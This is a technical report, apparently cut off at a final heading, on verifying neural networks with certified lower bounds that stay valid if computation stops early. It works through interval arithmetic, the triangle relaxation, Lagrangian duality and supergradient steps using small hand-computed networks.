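# Anytime verification of neural networks: bounds that stay valid when the computation is stopped early

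## The verification problem and what it means to stop early

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input from a given set. Testing cannot do this because it checks only finitely many inputs, and the set is usually infinite. Much of the early interest came from image classifiers, which can misclassify an image after small, carefully chosen changes to its pixels. The field has since widened, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that include networks for aircraft collision avoidance, estimating the remaining life of aircraft components and controlling a quadrotor.

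Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem as an implication: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. Take a network that reads a grey-scale picture of a handwritten digit and returns ten scores, one for each digit, the highest score being its answer. One particular picture shows a 7, and the network classifies it correctly. The set X contains every picture that differs from this one by at most ε in each pixel, say ε = 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The requirement is that the score for 7 stays above the score for 1. Whether it does depends on a single number:

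m = the minimum, over all pictures x in X, of (score of 7 on x) − (score of 1 on x)

This number is the margin. If it is positive, the network doesn't classify any allowed picture of the 7 as a 1. We repeat the calculation for the other eight wrong digits, and the smallest of the nine results is the margin for the classification as a whole. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness this way.

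The requirement here is linear in the scores, so we can merge it into the network's last layer and treat the difference as the network's only output. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) does the same with requirements that combine several linear inequalities by "and" and "or", which takes a few extra layers. Verification then always means determining the sign of the minimum output. Some papers, such as *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018), instead maximise the violation of the requirement, so a negative maximum means that the requirement holds.

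### Why the exact margin is hard to find

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a ReLU to each result.

If we knew which ReLUs were active (positive input) and which were inactive, the network would be a single linear function. Linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, could then find the minimum in polynomial time. But k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. ACAS Xu, a well-known family of collision-avoidance networks, has 300 ReLUs per network, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first verification runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per property, and some did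 not finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the underlying question, whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output, is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can answer every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show membership in NP, the original argument guessed a violating input without showing that such an input can always be written compactly. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on or off, then use linear programming to find the input. The difficulty in their version lies in choosing this pattern, so the problem becomes polynomial when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. It remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

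A violating input, once found, is easy to check by running the network on it. A verifier has to prove that no such input exists, and there is in general no comparably short certificate of this.

### Bounds from below and from above

A proof does not need the exact margin m. A calculation can instead yield a certified bound, which is a number L guaranteed to satisfy L ≤ m. If L is positive, then m is also positive and the requirement holds. A certified bound of 0.02 therefore proves the requirement even when the true margin is 1.5.

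Upper bounds take much less computation to find. The output at any allowed picture is an upper bound, because the minimum cannot exceed it. Attack algorithms search for pictures that make the output small, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the output and moves the result back into the allowed set. If an attack finds a picture with a negative output, that picture is a counterexample and the requirement is false. If the attack fails, we can conclude very little. Dvijotham and colleagues warn that an attack may end far from the worst case, and that weak attacks have led people to call networks robust when a stronger attack would have broken them.

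A verifier is sound if it never declares a false requirement true, so even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it decides every requirement correctly given enough time. Verifiers that only compute a lower bound are normally sound but incomplete, because a negative bound can mean either that the requirement is false or that the bound is too loose.

### Intervals and triangles

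To get a lower bound, we replace the network with something easier to minimise. The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper limits layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the reverse. If x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], then z = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 lies between 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. After the ReLU, the range is [0, 1.5].

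The limits from interval arithmetic are always valid, but they ignore how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both compute x, with x in [0, 1], their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so in a deep network the interval on the final output is often too wide to prove anything useful.

The limits are still useful as ingredients. De Palma and colleagues call proved limits on the input of each ReLU *intermediate bounds*, and here they are l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always active and behaves as the identity. If u ≤ 0 it always outputs zero. Only an ambiguous ReLU, with l < 0 < u, needs approximating. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the exact relation between its input z and output y by three inequalities:

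- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The permitted pairs (z, y) fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. For l = −1 and u = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ ½(z + 1), so a neuron whose input is 0 may output anything from 0 to ½, although the real neuron outputs 0. Narrower intermediate bounds shrink the triangle. For example, with l = −0.2 and u = 1, the excess at z = 0 is at most 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

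Doing this at every ambiguous ReLU turns the problem into a linear program, the triangle relaxation. Every true behaviour of the network satisfies the program's constraints, but so do many behaviours the network can never show. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the minimum of the relaxation, p, satisfies p ≤ m.

The linear program can be used to tighten its own intermediate bounds. Ehlers minimises and maximises each neuron's value in turn, builds a tighter program from the resulting bounds, and repeats. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron, and practical networks can have millions of neurons. De Palma and colleagues note that the usual compromise is to compute intermediate bounds with a fast method and use the slower relaxation only for the final output.

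### What a stopped verifier has in hand

Even a linear program can take too long to solve on a large network, and an exact search can take far longer, so it matters what a verifier can return if it is stopped early. AI researchers studied this question well before neural network verification existed, for problems where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the computation. Zilberstein (1996) surveys that work in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*. An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still return a valid answer, usually a better one after more time. A contract algorithm also trades time for quality, but it must be given its time limit before it starts and may return nothing if stopped sooner. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, count both kinds as anytime and call the first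 kind interruptible. Dvijotham and colleagues call their verifier anytime in the interruptible sense, which is how this report uses the word from here on.

One can build an anytime algorithm from a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly with growing time limits. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the worst-case slowdown of this construction, which goes back to Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein in 1991. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8, … seconds. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run finishes. Just before the 8-second run finishes, for example, almost 15 seconds have passed and the longest completed run lasted 4. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest completed run approaches 4 as the runs lengthen, so at any time t there is a completed run of length at least t/4. No other schedule has a better worst case. A verifier with a fixed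 time limit can therefore always be made interruptible, though it may take up to four times as long. Each certified bound lies at or below the same margin, so one can keep the largest found so far, even if a later run returns a smaller one.

For a verifier, the "valid answer" is a certified bound. Suppose the lower bound on the worst-case margin is −0.3 when time runs out, and an attack has found an image with a margin of 0.4. The worst-case margin must then lie between −0.3 and 0.4. Its sign is still unknown, but a later run can start from this interval. A yes/no verdict would settle whether the network meets the requirement, but it doesn't show how close the network came to failing.

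A third possibility is that the verifier has neither. Suppose a search checks on/off patterns one at a time and has cleared half of them. Without a bound for the rest, it can't show whether the requirement holds, because one bad pattern is enough to violate it.

An ordinary linear programming solver can also fail to give a valid bound when stopped early. Suppose the solver moves through points that satisfy the relaxation's constraints, lowering the objective as it goes. Until it finishes, its current value is at or above the relaxation's minimum p. If it stops at 0.4 when p is −0.2, anyone who takes 0.4 as a lower bound will claim a proof that the relaxation does not support. The value 0.4 is not necessarily an upper bound on the margin either, because the point may not correspond to anything the real network computes. To give a valid lower bound at every step, a method has to approach p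 from below. Weak duality, the subject of the next section, makes this possible.

Competitions give points only for verdicts. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues report, a correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns none. A verifier that had pushed its bound to −0.001 gets the same score as one that crashed. Undecided problems are not rare on difficult networks. On six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the classifiers, the undecided share was 14.33%. The published count does not show how close the bounds were to zero.

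### Two gaps behind a loose bound

When a certified bound L is still negative at the deadline, one would like to know whether more time would help. The distance to the margin splits into two parts:

m − L = (m − p) + (p − L)

The part p − L is the optimisation gap, which remains because the method has not yet reached the best bound its relaxation allows. More iterations can close it. The part m − p is the relaxation gap, which more iterations on the same relaxation cannot reduce.

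Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Two inputs, each between −1 and 1, feed two ReLUs with outputs u₁ and u₂. The weights ensure that u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both outputs are positive. Either output can reach 2, but only while the other is 0. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value over the reachable pairs is 1. A convex relaxation of the first part of the network replaces the reachable pairs with a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This set must include (2, 0) and (0, 2), and therefore their midpoint (1, 1), where the expression equals 0. The margin is 1, but no convex relaxation that handles the network layer by layer can certify more than 0, even if it treats all the neurons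 of a layer jointly and as tightly as possible. The triangle relaxation is weaker still. They also prove that for any given error, some network has a relaxation gap at least that large.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how much this matters on trained networks. They compared a greedy method, which computes a bound in one backward pass without further optimisation, with the exact solution of the triangle relaxation. As a reference they used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents each ReLU exactly with a 0/1 variable and is complete if it has enough time; they gave it an hour. The table shows two networks with the same architecture (two hidden layers of 100 neurons) on handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. The first three rows give the share of test images left without a proof of robustness, and the last gives the share for which MILP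 found a counterexample.

| | Trained against PGD attacks | Trained to have good relaxed bounds |
|---|---|---|
| No proof, greedy method | 71.34% | 18.32% |
| No proof, exact triangle relaxation | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| No proof, MILP | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Counterexample, MILP | 16.25% | 14.45% |

For the network trained against attacks, solving the relaxation exactly raises the share of images verified by about 10 percentage points. MILP adds another 27 points, which are images that meet the requirement but that the triangle relaxation cannot verify even when solved exactly. The exact method also used linear programs to tighten the intermediate bounds, so some of the 10 points come from smaller triangles rather than better optimisation and, if anything, the figure overstates the optimisation gap. For the network trained with relaxed bounds in mind, both differences are under 3 points.

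How much extra running time helps depends on both the network and the verifier. When the relaxation gap dominates, the verifier has to change the relaxation. It can tighten the intermediate bounds, add constraints that link several neurons, or split the problem into cases with fewer ambiguous ReLUs, as branch and bound does.

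## A small network worked by hand

Weak duality is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by eye. Take one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs, and the output

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For any x, one of the two ReLUs is zero and the other equals |x|, so f(x) = 1.5 − |x|. The output is smallest at x = 1 and x = −1, where it equals 0.5. The margin m is therefore 0.5, and the requirement f(x) > 0 holds. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because it gives each ReLU the range [0, 1], which makes the lower bound on the output 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

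### Weak duality

Call the inputs of the two ReLUs z₁ and z₂. Verifying the network then means minimising 1.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) subject to two equations, z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, with all three numbers in [−1, 1]. Without the equations the problem would be trivial, because we could choose each number separately. Lagrangian relaxation removes them and adds a term to the objective for each one:

L(x, z, μ) = 1.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ + x)

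The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ set how much the objective changes when a constraint is violated. For each unit by which z₁ exceeds x, the objective rises by μ₁. For fixed μ₁ and μ₂, the dual function d(μ) is the smallest value of L as x, z₁ and z₂ range independently over [−1, 1].

Weak duality is the statement that d(μ) ≤ m for every choice of μ. The proof has two steps:

1. A true behaviour of the network satisfies both equations, so z₁ − x and z₂ + x are zero and the added terms vanish. There L equals f(x), whatever the prices are. The smallest value of L over the true behaviours is therefore m.
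2. The dual function minimises L over a larger set, which contains all the true behaviours and many other combinations. Extra candidates can lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, but they can't raise it. So d(μ) ≤ m.

The argument holds even if the multipliers are poor or the optimisation hasn't finished. Fisher (1985), in *An Applications Oriented Guide to Lagrangian Relaxation*, gives the same two-step proof for inequality constraints, whose multipliers must also be nonnegative so that the added term pushes the objective in the safe direction. Our constraints are equations, so the two multipliers can be any real numbers. Dvijotham and colleagues apply the argument to every layer of a deep network at once.

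### Computing the bound

To calculate d(μ), we collect the terms of L by variable:

L = 1.5 + [μ₁z₁ − ReLU(z₁)] + [μ₂z₂ − ReLU(z₂)] + (μ₂ − μ₁)x

Each variable now appears in only one part, so we can minimise the parts separately. The graph of μz − ReLU(z) is a straight line from z = −1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Its minimum must therefore lie at −1, 0 or 1, where it takes the values −μ, 0 and μ − 1. The last part is smallest at x = 1 or x = −1, depending on the sign of μ₂ − μ₁, and contributes −|μ₁ − μ₂|. Together:

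d(μ) = 1.5 + min(−μ₁, 0, μ₁ − 1) + min(−μ₂, 0, μ₂ − 1) − |μ₁ − μ₂|

This takes a few comparisons and no linear program. De Palma and colleagues use the same shortcut for ambiguous ReLUs in large networks. They evaluate three points per neuron and keep the smallest value.

With both multipliers at zero, d(0, 0) = 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which equals the interval-arithmetic bound. z₁ and z₂ can then vary independently of x without penalty, so both ReLUs take the input 1, although x and −x can't both be 1.

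The best possible value of d(μ) is also easy to find here. The numbers −μ and μ − 1 add up to −1, so at least one of them is −0.5 or lower. Each ReLU therefore contributes at most −0.5, and d(μ) is at most 0.5. Setting μ = (0.5, 0.5) reaches this value, which equals the margin. At μ = (1, 0) the formula gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, which is still a valid lower bound on f(x) but a useless one, worse than the bound from interval arithmetic.

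### Raising the bound step by step

On a real network we can't read the best prices off a formula, so we have to search for them. Suppose that at the current prices μ the minimum of L occurs at certain values of x, z₁ and z₂. The amounts by which these values violate the two equations form a vector:

g = (z₁ − x, z₂ + x)

This vector shows how to change the prices. If we keep x, z₁ and z₂ fixed and move to other prices μ′, L changes by exactly g · (μ′ − μ), because L is linear in the prices. The true minimum at μ′ can only be lower, so

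d(μ′) ≤ d(μ) + g · (μ′ − μ) for every μ′

A vector with this property is a supergradient of d. The inequality rules out any improvement in directions that point away from g, so the search moves along g:

new μ = μ + (step size) × g

*Subgradient Methods* (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008) describes the rule in terms of prices. The price of a resource goes up when its use exceeds the budget and down when some is left over. In our example, the price of exceeding x goes up if z₁ is larger than x.

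We start at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.3. The two multipliers stay equal throughout, so x has no effect on L. We can therefore choose any value for x, and we use x = 0.

| Steps taken | (μ₁, μ₂) | z₁ and z₂ at the minimum | g | d(μ) | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.3) | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | −1, −1 | (−1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
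| 3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After one step the bound is 0.1. This is positive, which proves the requirement f(x) > 0, so a verifier could stop there, even though the bound is still 0.4 below the margin. If it continues, the second step raises the bound to 0.3 and the third lowers it back to 0.1. From then on the multipliers alternate between (0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6).

The drop at the third step is normal for this kind of method. Boyd and Mutapcic, who minimise and so have the signs reversed, note that a step can make the objective worse, so it is common to keep the best value found so far. The supergradient pseudocode of De Palma and colleagues instead returns the value at the final dual variables. If stopped after three steps on our example, it would return 0.1, which is a valid bound but weaker than the 0.3 it had already reached.

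### How long the steps should be

If the steps are short enough, each one brings the multipliers closer to their best values. At (0.6, 0.6) the bound is 0.2 below its best value and the squared length of g is 2. Boyd and Mutapcic's convergence proof implies that a step size below 2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.2 is short enough here. Our step size of 0.3 is above this limit, and the multipliers overshoot.

The obvious fix is to shrink the steps, but they must not shrink too fast. Fisher shows this on a hand-worked planning problem with a single price, and the same thing happens here. If we halve the step size each time, starting from 0.3, the bounds are 0.1, 0.4, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, approaching 0.5. If we divide it by three each time, the steps add up to only 0.45, so the prices approach (0.45, 0.45) and the bound never exceeds 0.4. Halving works only because the first step was long enough. Starting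 from 0.2, the steps would add up to 0.4, and the bound would never exceed 0.3. Convergence is guaranteed if the step sizes tend to zero while their sum grows without limit, as with 0.3, 0.3/2, 0.3/3, 0.3/4 and so on.

The choice of x also matters. Fisher notes that when several values give the same minimum, the method picks one arbitrarily. We picked x = 0 at the start. If we had picked x = 1, the violations would have been (0, 2), and the first step would have led to (0, 0.6), where the bound is −0.7. The next step leads to (0.6, 0), where the bound is also −0.7, and the one after that returns to (0, 0.6). With a constant step size of 0.3, this run never improves on its starting bound of −0.5. The theory allows this. For a constant step size α, Boyd and Mutapcic prove only that the best value ends up within G²α/2 of the optimum, where G is an upper limit on the length of g. Here G² = 8,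 so the best bound is only guaranteed to end up no lower than 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7.

The general guarantee on speed is also weak. According to Boyd and Mutapcic, guaranteeing an accuracy of ε takes (RG/ε)² steps, where R is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. In our example RG = 2, so a guaranteed accuracy of 0.01 takes 40,000 steps. The run with halved step sizes reaches that accuracy in six. Users therefore know little in advance about how long such a method will take, but they can read off the current bound at any time.

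We can choose a better step size if we know roughly where the search should end. Boris Polyak proposed dividing the distance to the optimal value by the squared length of g. The optimal value is normally unknown, so Fisher's rule instead uses the value of the best known feasible solution, which for a verifier is the lowest output an attack has found. Suppose an attack on our network has tried x = 1 and found the output 0.5. At (0, 0) the bound is −0.5, so the rule gives a step size of (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and a single step with x = 0 reaches (0.5, 0.5). The bound is now 0.5, the same as the output at x = 1, so the margin is exactly 0.5 and the search is over.

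This example is a lucky case because the best bound equals the lowest output. On most networks there is a gap between the two, so the rule's target is too high and its steps are too long. To correct for this, Fisher multiplies the step size by a factor, usually 2 at the start, and halves the factor whenever the bound has not improved for a set number of steps.

### Why a half-finished primal search proves nothing

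The search for Lagrange multipliers is the dual problem. The primal problem is the original minimisation over inputs and neuron values. For this network, the triangle relaxation of the primal problem allows each ReLU output y to lie anywhere between ReLU(z) and ½(z + 1). The two upper limits are ½(x + 1) and ½(1 − x), which add up to 1 for every x, so the minimum of the relaxation is p = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This equals the margin, so there is no relaxation gap here and any shortfall comes from stopping early. Salman and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks in general, the relaxation's minimum p is also the best value the dual function can reach.

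Suppose a solver is working on the triangle relaxation directly and we interrupt it at x = 0, with both ReLU outputs at 0.25. This point satisfies all the constraints, because at x = 0 each output may lie between 0 and 0.5. The objective there is 1.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.0. Reporting 1.0 as a lower bound would mean claiming that f(x) ≥ 1 for every allowed x, which is false, since f(1) = 0.5. The solver approaches p from above, so its value is a lower bound only once it reaches p, and we need a separate argument to show that it has.

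Such an argument can come from multipliers, even in a method that moves through primal points. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, describe a verifier of this kind. It sets each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1, which says how far the output lies between the lower and upper edges of its triangle. They start with all these numbers at 0.5, and for our network at x = 0 this gives exactly the point above. At every step they also compute multipliers from the gradient of the objective and use them to form a lower bound. In our example, the multipliers amount to replacing each ReLU by the upper edge of its triangle:

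f(x) ≥ 1.5 − ½(x + 1) − ½(1 − x) = 0.5 for every x in [−1, 1]

The same starting point gives a primal value of 1.0, which proves nothing about the network, and a bound of 0.5 from the multipliers, which is already the best possible. Further work could improve the bound by at most the gap between these two values, and Bunel and colleagues use this gap to decide when to stop. In their experiments, the method stopped once the relative gap fell below 1%, or after 50 iterations. Some linear programming algorithms also keep usable multipliers as they run, so they can be stopped early with a valid bound.

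### Why the neurons need limits

Throughout the calculation we kept z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1. The equations z₁ = x and z₂ = −x imply these bounds, but the relaxation removes the equations, so we have to impose the bounds separately.

Suppose we drop the limits on z₁ and z₂ and keep only those on x. If μ₁ is greater than 0, we can make μ₁z₁ − ReLU(z₁) as low as we like by moving z₁ towards minus infinity. If μ₁ is less than 1, we can do the same by moving z₁ towards plus infinity, because the expression equals (μ₁ − 1)z₁ for positive z₁. Every real number is greater than 0 or less than 1, so every choice of multipliers gives d(μ) = −∞. Weak duality still holds, but the bound contains no information. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also warns that some multipliers give a bound of minus infinity.

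Finite limits on the variables make every multiplier usable in many problems besides neural network verification. The textbook dual of a linear program requires the multipliers to satisfy a set of equations exactly, which an arbitrary guess almost never does. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, prove that if every variable has finite lower and upper limits, any guess that meets the sign conditions can be completed into a valid bound. The multipliers of the limits make up the difference in the equations, which lowers the bound. The term −|μ₁ − μ₂| in our formula is a reduction of this kind. It is zero when μ₁ = μ₂, and at (1, 0) it lowers the bound by 1. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck use a neural network to predict the multipliers. This network doesn't need to be verified, since a bad prediction can only loosen the bound. The resulting bounds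 were within 0.5% of the optimum on average, and computing them was about 1,000 times faster than finding the solution with commercial interior-point solvers.

For the same reason, old multipliers stay usable when the problem changes. Deza, Badilla and Dey (2026) use this in *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* for planning problems such as scheduling power plants, where the same model is solved every day with slightly different data. In our network, suppose retraining changes the first ReLU's input from x to 0.9x. The old multipliers (0.5, 0.5) now leave a remainder of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 on x, and the bound becomes 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The new network's margin is still 0.5, so the bound is nearly tight without any new search. Deza and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss from reusing old multipliers in a linear program grows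 at most in proportion to the size of the change.

The width of the limits on z₁ and z₂ determines how good the bound can get. If we only knew that z₁ and z₂ lie between −10 and 10, the best dual variables would still be (0.5, 0.5), but the bound there would be 1.5 − 5 − 5 = −8.5, and further optimisation could not prove f(x) > 0. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore first run the same dual method on individual neurons to narrow their limits. They can stop each run early too, because an unfinished run still gives a valid limit.

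Limits that are too narrow are worse because they can make the bound invalid. Suppose a programming error restricts z₁ and z₂ to [−0.5, 0.5]. The set we minimise over no longer contains the true behaviours at x = 1 and x = −1, so the second step of the proof fails. At (0.5, 0.5) the calculation returns 1.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.0, twice the actual margin.

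## Lagrangian relaxation of a whole network

The network worked by hand had a single layer of ReLUs. In 2018 Dvijotham and colleagues extended the same relaxation to networks of any depth by giving every equation in the network its own multiplier. They bound the violation of the requirement from above, so the signs are reversed here.

### A multiplier for every equation

We can see how this works by adding a second layer to the earlier network. The input x still lies in [−1, 1], and the first two ReLUs still receive z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. Call their outputs y₁ and y₂. A third ReLU now receives z₃ = y₁ + y₂ − 0.5, and the network returns

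f(x) = 1 − ReLU(z₃)

Since y₁ + y₂ = |x|, the third ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the margin is 0.5. Interval arithmetic lets y₁ and y₂ equal 1 at the same time, so it gives z₃ the range [−0.5, 1.5] and the output a lower bound of −0.5.

There are two kinds of equation to relax. The linear equations say how each neuron's input depends on the previous layer, and they get multipliers μ. The activation equations say that y₁ = ReLU(z₁) and y₂ = ReLU(z₂), and they get multipliers λ. The last ReLU needs no λ because we can write it directly into the objective:

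L = 1 − ReLU(z₃) + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ + x) + μ₃(z₃ − y₁ − y₂ + 0.5) + λ₁(y₁ − ReLU(z₁)) + λ₂(y₂ − ReLU(z₂))

After we collect the terms by variable, each part contains at most one variable, so we can minimise each part separately over the range that interval arithmetic allows.

| Part of L | Range | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| μ₃z₃ − ReLU(z₃) | [−0.5, 1.5] | min(−0.5μ₃, 0, 1.5(μ₃ − 1)) |
| (λ₁ − μ₃)y₁, and the same for y₂ | [0, 1] | min(0, λ₁ − μ₃) |
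| μ₁z₁ − λ₁ReLU(z₁), and the same for z₂ | [−1, 1] | min(−μ₁, 0, μ₁ − λ₁) |
| (μ₂ − μ₁)x | [−1, 1] | −\|μ₁ − μ₂\| |

The certified bound is the sum of these minima plus the constant 1 + 0.5μ₃. It is −0.5 when all multipliers are zero, the same bound that interval arithmetic gives. It rises to 0.25 when μ₃ = λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.75 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.375, which proves that the output is always positive.

The general formula has the same parts. Suppose layer k computes zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ and then xₖ = h(zₖ), where the subscripts now count layers, x₀ is the input and h is the activation function. After K layers the output is c·x_K + d. The Lagrangian is

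L = c·h(z_K) + d + Σₖ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖxₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σₖ λₖ·(xₖ − h(zₖ))

with the second sum stopping at layer K − 1. It splits into three kinds of subproblem:

- For each neuron's input z, minimise μz − λh(z) between its intermediate bounds. In the last layer, −c takes the place of λ.
- For each hidden neuron's output, minimise a number times that output. The minimum is at the lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of the number.
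- For the network's input, minimise a linear function over the allowed set.

The numbers in the last two come from multiplying the μ's by the transposed weight matrices, which takes about as much work as one backward pass of training. A verifier can therefore evaluate the bound thousands of times on a network for which solving a linear program would be too slow.

Only the third subproblem involves the set of allowed inputs, so the method works for any bounded set over which linear functions are easy to minimise, even if the set isn't convex. For example, if an attacker can change at most k pixels, each by at most ε, then changing the k pixels that lower the linear function the most gives the minimum.

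### The problem at a single neuron

For an ambiguous ReLU with limits l and u, we find the minimum of the function μz − λReLU(z) by comparing three points, as in the one-layer network:

min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u)

If the ReLU is always active or always inactive, the function is a single straight line, so we only need to compare its values at the two ends.

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth step from 0 to 1, needs a little calculus. The minimum of μz − λσ(z) is either at one of the limits or at a point where the slope is zero. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the second case requires σ(1 − σ) = μ/λ. This has solutions only when μ/λ lies between 0 and ¼, and they are

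σ(z) = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))

We recover z from z = log(σ/(1 − σ)). For example, with μ = 0.16, λ = 1 and limits of −2 and 4 on z, the slope is zero where σ(z) is 0.2 or 0.8, which means z = −1.386 or z = 1.386. The function is −0.439 at z = −2, −0.422 at z = −1.386, −0.578 at z = 1.386 and −0.342 at z = 4, so the minimum is −0.578. For tanh, the slope is zero where tanh(z) = ±√(1 − μ/λ).

This minimum has to be correct because, if the calculation misses the lowest point at a neuron, the result may not be a valid bound, whereas poor multipliers only loosen it. The final sigmoid formula in the appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues omits the conversion from σ back to z, which the derivation just before it includes. Anyone who used the printed formula in our example would test z = 0.2 and z = 0.8 and report a minimum of −0.562, which is 0.016 too high. In a large network, such errors add up across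 neurons.

If an activation function has no closed form, we can divide the range into short pieces. On each piece we minimise μz and −λh(z) separately and add the two minima, and we take the lowest sum over all pieces. For the sigmoid above, pieces of width 0.1 give −0.594, which is 0.016 too low, so the bound is slightly looser but still valid. Taking the smallest value on a grid of points would not be safe, because the true minimum can lie between two grid points.

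More recent work on general activation functions replaces each function with straight lines and adjusts the lines by gradient steps. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), for example, reports how many requirements its method proves at the start and after 20 steps.

### What the two theorems guarantee

In their first theorem, Dvijotham and colleagues prove weak duality for the whole network, meaning that any values of λ and μ give a certified bound. They also prove that finding the best values is a convex optimisation problem. If we hold all the neuron values fixed, L is linear in the multipliers. The dual function is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is concave. A concave function has no local maximum lower than the global one, so the search can't get stuck at a poor set of multipliers, although it can still be slow.

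The second theorem is that, for ReLU networks, the best bound the dual function can give equals the minimum of Ehlers's triangle relaxation. This holds even though the Lagrangian contains the exact ReLU, because each neuron's subproblem minimises a linear function of the pair (z, ReLU(z)), and a linear function takes its minimum over a triangle at one of the corners. The corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which all lie on the true ReLU, so minimising over the exact function or over the triangle gives the same answer.

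In our example, the upper edge of the third neuron's triangle is 0.75(z₃ + 0.5) = 0.75(y₁ + y₂). The first layer's triangles limit y₁ + y₂ to at most 1, so the relaxation's minimum is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. We reached this value above, and no other multipliers can improve on it with these intermediate bounds.

Salman and colleagues extended the second theorem to sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, replacing the triangle with the smallest convex region that contains the function's graph between its two limits. The method therefore has the same relaxation gap as a linear program, but it is faster and can be stopped early. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) rearranged the dual so that its bounds are at least as tight as those of the 2018 version and can still be read off at any time.

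In general, nobody can tell before a run how tight the bound will be. Dvijotham and colleagues prove two exceptions for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, where the input may move at most ε from its starting point. If ε is below a threshold that depends on the weights, a simple iteration converges to the exact worst case. For larger ε, one can replace the network with a quadratic approximation and minimize it exactly. This gives the margin to within κε³, where κ also depends on the weights, so subtracting κε³ from the minimum gives a certified bound. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are too strong for most practical networks.

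### The dual of Wong and Kolter

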